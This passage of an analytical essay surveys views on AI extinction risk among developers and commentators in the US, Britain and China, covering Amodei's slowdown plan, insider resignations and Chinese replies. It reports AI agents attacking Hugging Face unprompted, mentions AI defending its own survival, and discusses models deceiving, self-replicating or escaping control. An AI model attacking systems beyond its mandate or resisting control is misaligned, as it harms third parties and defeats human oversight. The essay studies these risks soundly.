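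Altman himself did not sign, according to The Standard, though he said the same week that developers might have to slow down. Musk's company xAI is conspicuously missing from the list, as Mowshowitz notes, although Musk had signed the 2023 letter asking for an actual pause. A missing signature therefore doesn't show that a company's owner or chief executive is unconcerned.

Staff at Chinese companies faced a more obvious obstacle to signing. *Pacing the Frontier* is a request to the US government, supported by the non-profits Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, according to The Business Times' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*. A DeepSeek engineer who signed would have been publicly asking her country's main rival to take the lead in controlling her industry. It is also unclear whether such engineers were invited to sign. Their absence is therefore almost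 no evidence of what they think about existential risk.

The near-absence of Mistral employees is a little more informative, because a French engineer would have had less to fear politically from signing such a request. At OpenAI's signing rate, a company with 1,000 employees would have contributed about 33 names. But Mistral's management had not endorsed the statement, as OpenAI's had, and an engineer there may have had no colleague to pass it on. A petition to the European Union with the same wording and the same effort to collect signatures would test opinion in Paris more fairly.

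Investors as such had no place on a list of employees, but some were involved with the superintelligence statement. Richard Branson, the British entrepreneur and investor, signed it, and Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in DeepMind, co-founded the institute that published it, according to SiliconANGLE. Both men are wealthy enough to say what they like about AI. A manager at a venture fund or a pension fund must answer to clients, and might keep quiet despite having the same fears.

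## Developers and commentators in North America and Britain

The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI have all said that advanced AI could end in catastrophe, and all four companies are still building it. In September 2026, some Anthropic staff described the danger more bluntly than their leaders usually do, which started a public argument about whether the companies believed their own warnings. Some prominent people in the region think the danger is exaggerated, while others think all work on superintelligence should stop.

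### Why they build something they fear

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026) gives medicine as his first reason for building AI. He writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He argues that if careful developers refused to build it, the world would lose those benefits or authoritarian governments would get the technology first.

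He also thinks that a careful company can make its competitors more careful, which he calls the "Race to the Top". *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) gives hiring as an example. When someone joins Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few candidates do this, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He thinks developers' choices change the odds of disaster, so he rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of it.

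This argument depends on how much a careful company speeds up everyone else. Suppose there is a 20% chance of disaster if a careless company leads and a 10% chance if a careful one does. If the careful company enters the race and has an even chance of leading, the overall risk falls from 20% to 15%. But if the extra competition makes both companies less careful and adds five percentage points to the risk whichever one leads, the overall risk returns to 20%. Amodei concedes that being ahead "accelerates the field". He believes Anthropic's record justifies the strategy, but nobody can observe what would have happened without Anthropic.

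Every company can also argue that it will be more careful than its rivals. Elon Musk and Sam Altman started OpenAI partly because they did not trust Google to control AGI, Amodei left OpenAI to start Anthropic, and Musk founded xAI in 2023. Each founder could believe this argument, but each new company added to the competition.

Sam Altman wrote in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Ten months later he co-founded OpenAI. In *Planning for AGI and Beyond*, an OpenAI statement from February 2023, he argued that the benefits of AGI were too great for society to want to stop its development forever, and that releasing gradually stronger systems would give people time to adapt. Demis Hassabis, who has not given a probability of catastrophe, told the podcaster Lex Fridman in July 2025 that the risk was above zero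 and probably not negligible, and that the sensible response was cautious optimism.

In March 2024 Musk put the chance that AI would end humanity at 10% to 20%, but thought a good outcome was more likely. When xAI launched its Grok 4 model in July 2025, he said that even if AI turned out badly, he would at least like to be alive to see it.

### September 2026

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced his resignation on X on 8 September. According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he wrote that AI's developers sincerely think it "could kill us all" by the end of the decade. He added that senior people chose more sensible-sounding words for the press but told him in private that they were afraid.

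His criticism of the companies was narrower than many headlines suggested. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out that he called their safety work inadequate to the pressure on it, not fake. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but expected a company under pressure to skip steps in overseeing its models. He also thought "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped people at Anthropic justify pressing ahead.

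Two Anthropic managers supported him in public. Evan Hubinger wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports that he considered existing chatbots a low extinction risk but worried about superintelligence that might arise once AI systems improved themselves. Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's work on supervising very capable models, wrote that more senior employees were generally more concerned. This is one manager's impression, and it differs from AI Impacts' finding that seniority made little difference among AI researchers as a whole. Perhaps senior staff at Anthropic see more alarming evidence, or perhaps the company promotes people who share its founders' worries.

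Paul Christiano, who had led alignment work at OpenAI, joined its board the same week. According to Axios, he wrote that if people built superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expected them to "permanently lose control of it", and that most people could then die.

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September, borrowing the name of the employees' July letter. He gave two reasons for wanting AI to advance more slowly. AI's growing ability to build its successors had made progress much faster since about the summer, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face without being asked to. According to Smartmania, a Czech technology site, investigators found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that roughly 700 had joined the attack.

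Amodei feared that within six to twelve months, a similar swarm that was more capable but no better behaved could take over the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thought this could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That is far short of extinction, though he expected the possible damage to keep growing as AI became more powerful.

He does not think slowing down would have made sense in 2023, because researchers would have had little use for the extra time. He compares studying the dangers of advanced AI with the models of that period to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so he thinks another year or two to study them could greatly reduce the risk.

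Under his plan, companies would go on training models, but more slowly. He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, while the other two require competitors or governments to act. Amodei wanted any slowdown to preserve the American lead over China, partly through restrictions on chip exports.

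Altman replied that he agreed on the need to pace frontier development and that OpenAI would also admit outside evaluators. Musk wrote, "Dario is right." According to Alberto Romero's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Hassabis also expressed support, while Donald Trump rejected a slowdown. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk later said research was unlikely to slow, although companies could keep new capabilities from the public. This approach would leave much of Amodei's worry unaddressed, because a company can still use an unreleased model to help build the next one.

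In November Amodei proposed legislation, including "speed limits" to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", but wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely.

### What the numbers refer to

The best-known estimates from the region look similar until one checks what each person was estimating:

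| Person | Date | Estimate | Event | Time span |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | March 2024 | 10% to 20% | End of humanity | None reported |
| Dario Amodei | 2025 | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None reported |
| Evan Hubinger | September 2026 | Over 10% | Extinction | Ten years |
| Geoffrey Hinton | September 2026 | About 10% | Extinction | Ten years |
| Neel Nanda | Autumn 2026 | At least 10% | Extinction | None reported |
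| Geoffrey Irving | Autumn 2026 | About 50% | Extinction | None reported |

Amodei's figure is more than twice Hubinger's minimum, but Amodei may be less worried, because "really, really badly" could include a dictatorship or an economic collapse that most people survive. International Business Times gives Amodei's range for a civilisational catastrophe as 10% to 25%.

Time spans can matter just as much. If the chance of extinction were 10% in every decade, the total would reach 50% after about 66 years. Someone who believed this could consistently give Hubinger's minimum for the next ten years and Irving's even odds for the long run. The two figures therefore need not conflict, although few people expect the risk to be that steady, since many think the danger is greatest around the arrival of superintelligence.

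The AI Impacts surveys show that estimates of this size are not unusual among AI researchers. Hubinger's and Hinton's timeframes are more unusual, because ten years is much shorter than the period the survey asked about.

### Palisade's interviews

After Coxon's resignation, Palisade Research, an American non-profit that studies the capabilities and motivations of AI systems, published online interviews with current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. It had filmed 22 people and published 12 of the interviews by the time Smartmania wrote about the series.

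Irving, who worked for OpenAI and Google DeepMind before he joined Britain's AI Security Institute, compared the chance of human extinction to a coin toss. Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, called his own figure of at least 10% absurdly high. He said he would leave if he did not believe his work directly reduced the risk. His reasoning resembles Amodei's argument for Anthropic, but an individual safety researcher probably adds much less competitive pressure than a new company.

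Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, expected a superintelligence to have almost godlike power. He thought that probably nobody would control it, and that nobody should therefore be allowed to build one.

Palisade acknowledges that the interviewees are not representative. It approached people through its own contacts, most of those who agreed had something they wanted to say, and members of safety teams are overrepresented. It also says it broadly agrees with Coxon. The only interviewee from Anthropic, Jeffrey Ladish, left that company and went on to lead Palisade. If only 1% of the staff at a company with 3,000 employees expected extinction, such a series could still choose from 30 people. The interviews are therefore useful for learning why some insiders are afraid, but not for estimating how many are.

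Irving also told Reuters that any of the companies could stop unilaterally, and that they overestimate how far the problem is purely one of coordination. Whether stopping would help depends on how close the other companies are. Romero considers Anthropic and OpenAI well ahead of everyone else. If he is right, a halt by either would remove the other's main competitor and much of its reason to hurry. A halt would achieve much less if several companies were only a month behind.

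### Hinton, Bengio and Yudkowsky

Geoffrey Hinton in Toronto and Yoshua Bengio in Montreal did much of the early work on the neural networks behind current AI. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers. In September 2026 he told the BBC's *Newsnight* that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade did not seem unreasonable, though he added that "nobody knows how to estimate it". He has also told CNN that anyone who gives such a probability is making "a wild guess".

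These remarks are more consistent than they may seem. Hinton is cautious mainly because nobody has built beings smarter than people before, so there is no record from which to calculate the odds. Someone in that position might write 10% to express ignorance, as they might give even odds on a coin they have never examined. Even so, Hinton clearly does not think the chance is as low as one in a million.

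Bengio concentrates on what governments should allow. He told Canada's House of Commons in March 2026 that companies should not deploy models that people could use against the public or that could evade human control, and that such models were "on the horizon". He is most worried about systems that act on their own instead of only answering questions. He also chairs the International AI Safety Report, whose 2026 edition concluded that the systems then in use could not take control of humanity. Bengio is still alarmed because he expects capabilities to improve faster than the means of control.

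Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in the Bay Area, thinks that superhuman AI built with current methods would kill everyone. He and Nate Soares make this argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They see no reason for AI to stop improving when it reaches human ability. Engineers grow neural networks through training instead of designing them part by part, so they cannot inspect what a system is planning. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that once a system can rewrite itself, the goals its makers tried to give it will no longer constrain it.

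He therefore wants governments to stop this research everywhere. He wrote in *Time* magazine in 2023 that they should be willing to bomb data centres that break an international limit on computing power.

Yudkowsky and Amodei disagree most sharply about whether studying today's models can make much more powerful ones safe. Amodei calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". Yudkowsky expects the methods that work on them to fail once a system can outwit its makers, who would then have no second attempt. Results from weaker models cannot easily settle this, because both men could expect the same results up to the point where Yudkowsky thinks everything would go wrong. In his view, an extra year or two of study would help only if it led to a halt or to a fundamentally different method.

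### Zuckerberg, Huang and Marcus

In *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, a July 2024 letter, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta argued against concentrating AI in a few cautious companies. He classed most catastrophic "science fiction" scenarios as unintentional harm, and argued that freely available models are safer in this respect because many outsiders can examine them. As for deliberate harm, he thought large institutions with more computing power could use the same models to hold off criminals. He also worried that a few companies or governments might control AI, a danger that limiting development to approved developers could worsen.

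The argument for open release is strongest against the assumption that secrecy makes AI safe, since outsiders cannot check a secret model. It is weaker for a system that could cause irreversible damage before anyone finds the fault, because Meta could not recall a model that thousands of people had already copied. Zuckerberg seems to have accepted part of this objection in *Personal Superintelligence* (July 2025), where he wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it released openly. He still wanted individuals to have superintelligence for their own purposes.

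Jensen Huang, then head of the chip company Nvidia (which says he resigned in November 2026), told reporters in Paris in June 2025 that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said about AI. He understood Amodei to believe that AI was so frightening that only Anthropic should build it. Huang replied that safe technology should be developed in the open, where others can check it, as in medicine. Amodei has denied wanting Anthropic to be the only developer. But Huang's point about openness identifies a weakness in the companies' position, because they ask the public to trust warnings about models that few outsiders have examined. Huang also had a large commercial interest in more companies building more AI.

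Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, wrote in his March 2023 essay *AI risk ≠ AGI risk* that his immediate worry was "mediocre" AI, which is unreliable but widely installed, rather than superintelligent machines escaping control. Mediocre AI can still spread false medical advice or help a criminal. He still signed the Future of Life Institute's letter calling for a pause that same month.

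The Hugging Face attack fits part of Marcus's argument, because agents that nobody considers superintelligent did something harmful that their makers had not intended. But "mediocre" no longer describes systems well if they can organise an attack among hundreds of copies of themselves. Marcus was writing in 2023 about the systems of that time and the near future, so his essay gives little reason to dismiss fears about the systems of 2027.

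### Whether talk of extinction is marketing

There are good reasons to suspect companies that warn about their own products. Saying that a product could destroy the world makes it sound powerful, and strict rules might suit large companies that can afford to follow them. Anthropic was weeks from selling shares to the public when Hubinger wrote his post, and Axios reports that many people took it for either a blunder or calculated "fear marketing". In January 2026 Amodei had warned of civilisation-level damage in a 38-page essay, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), and Quartz wrote that it also read as a "positioning statement".

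Still, the evidence that many of the speakers are sincere is fairly good. Altman and Amodei wrote about the dangers in 2015 and 2016, years before either had a chatbot to sell. Hinton and Bengio, who don't run AI companies, say much the same as company staff. Fear is also a risky way to advertise. The American computer scientist Cal Newport responded to Hubinger's post with *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, a reaction that a company is unlikely to want before selling shares.

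Coxon's resignation is more persuasive than another interview would have been, because he lost his Anthropic shares by resigning. He still held shares in OpenAI, but he had accused that company too, and Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* reports that Coxon pledged in November to donate his equity. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, who could point to no such sacrifice, told viewers of her Palisade interview that they should distrust her because the company pays her, according to Punto Informatico's *Superintelligenza artificiale*.

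Other resignations are weaker evidence that insiders fear extinction, because the people who left had different complaints. Alex Turner left Google DeepMind over a Pentagon contract that he thought lacked binding limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. He puts his p(doom) at 25%, according to Liron Shapira in *Google DeepMind AI Safety Researcher Who Just RESIGNED Says P(Doom) is 25%*, but also thinks alignment research is going better than expected. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned over the company's safety culture and is not especially worried about existential risk, according to Mowshowitz in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*. Counting every departure over "safety" as a warning of extinction would exaggerate how many insiders have quit for that reason.

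Companies can also show that they mean what they say by delaying something profitable. Anthropic had a working version of its Claude chatbot in the summer of 2022 but held it back, partly to avoid speeding up the AI race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and gained an enormous lead in public attention. Amodei writes that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or much of its commercial lead, although outsiders can't easily check how much it gave up each time.

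Commercial pressure has persisted, however. Amodei and Altman's agreement that the frontier needed pacing did not stop either of their companies from releasing a new flagship model that autumn. By 19 November, about two months after they had agreed, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra. These releases do not contradict Amodei's essay, since he expected progress to continue and still "seem fast".

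Anthropic tries to hire people who would make sacrifices for safety. An applicant told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that an interviewer had asked how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its shares became worthless. The question may help Anthropic find sincere employees, and it could explain why so many of its staff are worried. But applicants sacrifice nothing by answering it, and asking it requires little of Anthropic.

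The best evidence for self-interest comes from lobbying. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Rob Wiblin describes a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating privately. To stop a company from training a model, the Commerce Secretary would have to convince a court in Washington that the risk was imminent and that nothing less restrictive would work. The order would expire after 45 days. States could no longer halt a model over an imminent catastrophic risk. Wiblin is unsure whether even a credible 10% chance of human extinction in the following year would meet the bill's standard.

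Anthropic might reasonably want courts to prevent a government from shutting down a company for political reasons. But if Wiblin's reading is right, Anthropic, whose alignment lead sees more than a 10% chance of extinction within ten years, has proposed an emergency brake that might not work in such a case. People can sincerely fear AI and still prefer laws that let them make the decisions themselves. The sceptics have interests too. Nvidia earns more when companies build faster, and Meta would face more restrictions if governments took the warnings seriously.

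### The Bay Area, London, Toronto and Montreal

Serious concern about extinction extends beyond the Bay Area. Irving has worked on AI safety in London, Hinton lives in Toronto and Bengio lives in Montreal. But a few famous people cannot show how common a view is in any city, and these people are not independent of one another. Irving worked for OpenAI in San Francisco before he moved to London, and Yudkowsky's writings drew many safety researchers into the field, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*.

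Montreal's best-known AI researcher is among the most worried about existential risk, but universities there haven't necessarily shared his view generally. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that academics in general had mostly dismissed alignment and existential risk as "very fringe" until quite recently.

In London, some of the people who know most about advanced AI work for the government, which may limit what they say. According to Shapira's *AI Has Become Profoundly WEIRD, But Is Anyone Noticing?*, Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse left the AI Security Institute after a year as a communications officer so that she could speak freely. Her case suggests that public statements may understate concern in London, though one former official's experience is weak evidence. The University College London survey, the best comparison available, gives no sign that researchers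 in Britain differ from those elsewhere.

Opinions differ at least as much within the Bay Area as between these cities. Yudkowsky's institute is in Berkeley, less than fifty miles from the offices where Zuckerberg and Huang argued for building more AI. Coxon wrote that many people at OpenAI in San Francisco had "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while people at Anthropic, also in San Francisco, understood the stakes well but felt locked in a race to get there first.

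## Developers and commentators in China

Chinese scientists have publicly discussed the possibility of losing control of advanced AI since at least 2015. The heads of Chinese AI companies talk more about chips, customers and catching up with the United States than about this risk, although several of them are openly trying to build AGI. Their engineers seldom join the debate. When a DeepSeek engineer posted about it in September 2026, newspapers in countries including Paraguay and South Korea covered his post.

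### Scientists who warn about losing control

Huang Tiejun, a professor at Peking University, chairs the Beijing Academy of AI, a state-backed laboratory. In 2015 he wrote that nothing fundamental prevented people from building a machine that could surpass the human brain and then improve itself. He hoped such a "superbrain" would be less narrow-minded than people, but acknowledged that humanity might meet either "angels or devils", according to Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* In 2021 he and six colleagues published one of the first substantial Chinese papers on the dangers of AGI. They worried about models that nobody can interpret, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and uncontrollable machine "consciousness".

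Huang signed the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause. By 2025 he preferred to speed up work on defences, and compared slowing AI to blunting a spear because it is too sharp instead of building a stronger shield. Logogram points out that his own academy has produced little research on AI safety. He has consistently expected AGI around 2045, which may explain why he sounds less hurried than Evan Hubinger or Geoffrey Hinton, who both talk about extinction within ten years.

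Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, argues that safety should improve as fast as capability. He calls this the "AI-45° Law", because a graph of safety against capability would then be a 45-degree line. His laboratory follows this advice by doing much of China's best work on testing models for dangerous abilities, but his plan for keeping safety level with capability is less convincing. It starts with training a system to behave roughly as intended, then adds ways to inspect and correct it, and finally has the system reflect on its own values. Several of the techniques he lists, such as supervising a system more capable than its supervisors, are still research goals.

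Zhang Bo, who helped found AI research at Tsinghua University in 1978, thinks people have already begun to lose control of AI. In a 2022 speech he said people had expected to lose control of machines only when they approached human intelligence, but "we have already lost control while machines' intelligence remains so rudimentary". He was talking about neural networks that behave unpredictably, and his immediate concerns were bias and fraud with faked videos. He has also warned that people would lose control of machines more intelligent than themselves. He believes a machine can't become intelligent without some freedom from human control. If he is right, Zhou's 45-degree line may be impossible to follow beyond a certain point. Zhang is also chief scientist of RealAI, a company that sells protection for AI systems, so he has a commercial reason to emphasise the problem.

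Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences wrote in 2023 that a superintelligence might see humans the way humans see ants, and asked why it should treat humans kindly when they are unkind to other forms of life. Andrew Yao has expressed his concern by signing joint warnings.

### A study of Chinese and American statements

Many of the Chinese quotations that circulate in English come from *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024). Wasil and Durgin first searched for the usual Chinese term for AGI, then used the results to find other search terms, such as the Chinese for "existential risk" and "alignment". They favoured quotations from officials, senior academics, experts at frontier companies and people likely to advise the government. They followed a similar procedure for the United States.

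Some people in both countries fear an intelligence explosion or the loss of human control. Computer scientists at Peking University have written that an intelligence explosion would be catastrophic by default. Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua has compared AI to nuclear technology and suggested that humanity might have been better off never discovering uranium. Fang Binxing, best known for helping build China's internet censorship system, warned in 2020 that AI systems might harm people to defend their own "right to survive".

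Wasil and Durgin concluded that an "influential minority" of Chinese scholars had expressed concern about existential risk. They did not count how many scholars agreed or disagreed. They deliberately looked for statements that acknowledged extreme risks, so scholars who dismissed such risks would not have appeared in their results. "Influential" is better supported than "minority", since several of the people they quote run important institutes. "Minority" is probably right too, but they make no corresponding estimate for American scholars, so the phrase doesn't show that such concern is rarer in China.

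The comparison is also uneven because it is partly between professors and a chief executive. The American quotations include Dario Amodei's testimony to a Senate committee, while the Chinese ones come from academics and official documents, with none from a frontier developer. Yoshua Bengio, who lives in Montreal, is included with the Americans because he testified to the same committee.

### What company heads say about AGI

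Leaders of several Chinese developers met in Beijing on 10 January 2026 at AGI-Next, a conference organised by Zhipu and Tsinghua University. Tang Jie, Zhipu's founder and chief scientist, said that Chinese companies should "push AGI further for the world", according to Bloomberg's *China AI Leaders Warn of Widening Gap With US*. He also thought the American lead might be growing. Lin Junyang, who led the development of Alibaba's Qwen models, saw a less than 20% chance that any Chinese company would overtake OpenAI or Anthropic through a fundamental breakthrough in the next three to five years. He said OpenAI could devote enormous computing power to research, while Chinese companies used most of theirs to serve customers.

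Judging by the roughly half translated in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*, the discussion was mainly about technology, business models and competition with the United States. This reveals little about what the speakers feared, because Zhipu had gone public that week and its conference was an unlikely place to discuss extinction. Its chief executive, Zhang Peng, had signed one of the international warnings about existential risk two years earlier, so Zhipu's leaders, like their American counterparts, have warned about a technology they are trying to build.

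Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, told the company's cloud-computing conference in September 2025 that AGI was only a starting point and that Alibaba's ultimate aim was superintelligence that could improve itself. A year later the company announced plans for Qwen models with 5 trillion to 10 trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Its largest model at the time had about 2.4 trillion, according to UDN's *不聽美企喊放慢？*.

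ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* attributes DeepSeek's early drive to "AGI ambitions, open-source idealism, and national pride". It compares the company with OpenAI before ChatGPT, which was also well funded and mission-driven, but describes OpenAI's mission as *safe* superintelligence. ChinaTalk is an outside observer, and DeepSeek's staff may care about safety without making it part of the company's image.

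Other Chinese start-ups have become less ambitious. 陳 reports in *DeepSeek加速陸AI內捲！杭州「六小龍」風光 大模型「六小龍」集體走向落寞* that by February 2025, only three of six well-known model companies, Moonshot, Zhipu and StepFun, were still concentrating on AGI. Baichuan had turned to medicine, and 01.AI, founded by the investor Kai-Fu Lee, had split up part of its business. These companies changed course because of money and competition from DeepSeek, not because they had decided AGI was dangerous.

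### Whether China is racing to AGI

*China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence*, a 2025 article by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke in The Wire China, argues that the race is between American companies. According to the article, most of the Chinese government's influential advisers doubted that AGI was near and thought that current methods were promising but probably inadequate. China's leaders had not made AGI a national target, and it was unclear whether they wanted it. Their main aim was to spread AI through the economy so that the country would depend less on cheap exports. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke saw no sign of a state project on the scale of the Manhattan Project.

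Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke also explain why American companies might exaggerate the race. If the public believes China is about to win, a company can ask for more electricity, fewer regulations and access to copyrighted data. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that the Biden administration restricted chip exports partly out of concern that the first country to reach AGI would dominate permanently. The article draws on a paper Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote, so it isn't independent support for his view.

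The statements by Tang and Wu contradict only part of the argument, because a company can want AGI even if its government mainly wants better factories. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke argue persuasively about the state, for which budgets and plans are the best evidence, but less persuasively that "China" as a whole is not racing. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Zhipu and Moonshot build most of the country's leading models, and all four appear to want AGI. They are racing only if they also hurry because of their rivals, as the DeepSeek engineer who wrote in September 2026 said he did.

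Part of the argument may also be out of date. According to DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*, Xue Lan said in December 2026 that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors, had already begun. Xue heads an AI governance institute at Tsinghua and advises on policy. An adviser who believes that recursive self-improvement has begun probably thinks AGI is closer than the advisers of 2025 did. This doesn't show that the government has changed its aims.

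The dispute is relevant to existential risk because a race gives developers a reason to skip precautions. But developers in a country that isn't racing might be holding back because they are unworried about AGI, because they fear it, or because they lack chips.

### Reasons for calm

Chinese companies make their money from applications, so their leaders think about those first. Yao Shunyu, who left OpenAI to lead AI research at Tencent, told the AGI-Next conference about plans to link the company's assistant to users' chat history on WeChat. The professor at a Chinese university whom Field and colleagues interviewed also described companies that mostly wanted to earn money from AI. Commercial interest can't fully explain a difference between countries, because Anthropic and OpenAI also earn their money from customers.

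The shortage of chips is more specific to China. Yao said the main obstacles were software and manufacturing capacity, especially the lithography machines that print circuits onto chips. etnet's *【ＡＩ】路透：智譜、月之暗面或推遲發布旗艦模型* (2026) relays a Reuters report that American restrictions might delay Zhipu's next flagship model until 2027. One of the report's unnamed sources said Moonshot expected the time between its major versions to grow from the usual six months to twelve or more if it lost its overseas computing power. Developers in this position have little reason to fear that their own next model will escape human control. They could still fear that an American superintelligence might kill everyone, since being two years behind would not protect them. The shortage therefore better explains why they would have little interest in slowing down than why they would think extinction unlikely.

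Doubt about an intelligence explosion would lower that estimate more directly. Yao identified long-term memory and continual learning, the ability to keep learning after training, as unsolved problems. He said that researchers in China preferred safer projects and that nobody could be sure these problems were solvable. Some of the researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed also saw memory as an obstacle, so the doubt is not unique to China.

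Some people may also expect the state to deal with the danger. In July 2026 Xi Jinping called for laws, monitoring and early warning to keep AI under human control, according to Arab48's *مهندس في "ديب سيك" يحذر من احتكار الذكاء الاصطناعي المتقدم* (2026). Most students in the Beijing poll also supported regulation, though that does not mean they trust it to work. China still has no comprehensive AI law.

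Officials often understand AI risk as a threat to social and political order. A 2024 standard from TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, covers both this risk and loss of control. It tells companies to be careful with models that can deceive people, copy themselves or modify themselves. Its rules on forbidden speech are much more exact. The passages that Wasil and Durgin quote require a company to suspend a user who enters illegal or "unhealthy" information three times in a row or five times in a day, but they contain no comparable threshold for self-replication. A company that follows the standard will spend more effort on censorship than on loss of control, regardless of which its engineers consider more dangerous.

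### A post by a DeepSeek engineer

Liu Shengyu works at DeepSeek, where he writes kernels, the low-level programs that make a model run efficiently on its chips. On 13 September 2026 he published a personal essay on WeChat, and Irene Zhang translates parts of it in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (2026). Liu expected AI to match him at writing kernels within six months to a year. He continued the work because he believed that even if he slacked off or sabotaged the training of DeepSeek's models, other companies' models would end his career, so he had "no choice but to join the cruel arms race".

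Amodei also argues that others would build AI if he didn't, but his case for Anthropic is more hopeful than Liu's essay, which is closer to resignation. Liu does place some hope in his employer. ABC Color's *Un ingeniero de la china DeepSeek alerta contra la concentración* (2026) reports that he stayed at DeepSeek partly because it works on powerful AI and publishes it openly.

Liu saw two extreme futures. In one, AI would make everyone much richer, and in the other, a few companies would keep the best systems for themselves and leave everyone else with weak ones. He did not trust OpenAI or Anthropic to supply advanced AI openly and cheaply, and compared Anthropic's control of it to Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. He evidently thinks AGI could be extremely dangerous, but he fears the people who control it, while Hubinger fears that nobody will control it. Cheap, open models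 would reduce the danger Liu describes but might increase the one Hubinger fears, because nobody can recall a model after its release.

The essay had more than 100,000 views within two days. Liu then added that the opinions were his own and that criticising Anthropic had not been his main purpose. DeepSeek did not adopt his position or take a public one of its own on the American calls for a slowdown, according to Arab48. Liu worries about superhuman AI and keeps building it, but one viral post can't show how many other Chinese engineers share his worries.

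### Replies to the American calls for a slowdown

NDTV Profit's *16 AI Models In One Month* presents Liu's essay as a rejection of Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published the day before. Most of the other Chinese replies were more clearly aimed at Amodei and focused on what he had written about China. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he had asked Washington to stop selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China and to prevent Chinese companies from renting foreign computing power. He expected these measures to widen the American lead over the next three to five years. A Chinese developer who endorsed all of Amodei's essay would have supported restrictions on their own company.

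Relations between the United States and China were already bad. In February Anthropic had accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy the abilities of its Claude model, a practice called distillation. On 8 September American security agencies made a similar accusation against six Chinese companies. China's Commerce Ministry rejected the agencies' accusation the next day, but said it was still prepared to hold the AI talks that the two countries' leaders had agreed on, according to OhmyNews' *'AI 위협론', 미국과 중국의 입장은 어떻게 다른가*.

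Some Chinese commentators said the warnings themselves were commercially motivated. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen who once worked with Amodei, told the state newspaper Global Times that companies profit from making AI seem mysterious and dangerous, because a company that appears to decide the future of civilisation gains political importance and a higher valuation (*Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests*). American sceptics had made much the same accusation, which would apply equally if Amodei's claims were true.

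Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua, told the Singaporean newspaper *Lianhe Zaobao* for its article *中国回应AI“放缓论”倡多边主义 学者指中美AI合作需剥离战略竞争* that the disagreement was over how to balance safety with development and who would write the rules, not whether safety mattered. He thought China and the United States could start with limited, verifiable risks that neither wanted. His objection is the more useful one because it concerns something negotiators could change. An agreement that slowed both countries equally, without the chip restrictions, would show whether Chinese developers object to slowing down or to falling further behind.

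Chinese AI companies kept releasing models. Ten of the largest launched 16 in September, according to a count by the Japanese newspaper Nikkei, reported by UDN. The count is a crude measure of how fast they are approaching AGI, because it includes image and speech models, and many of the new language models were small and cheap. The reported delays at Zhipu and Moonshot suggest that work on the most powerful Chinese models was slowing at the same time, though not by choice.

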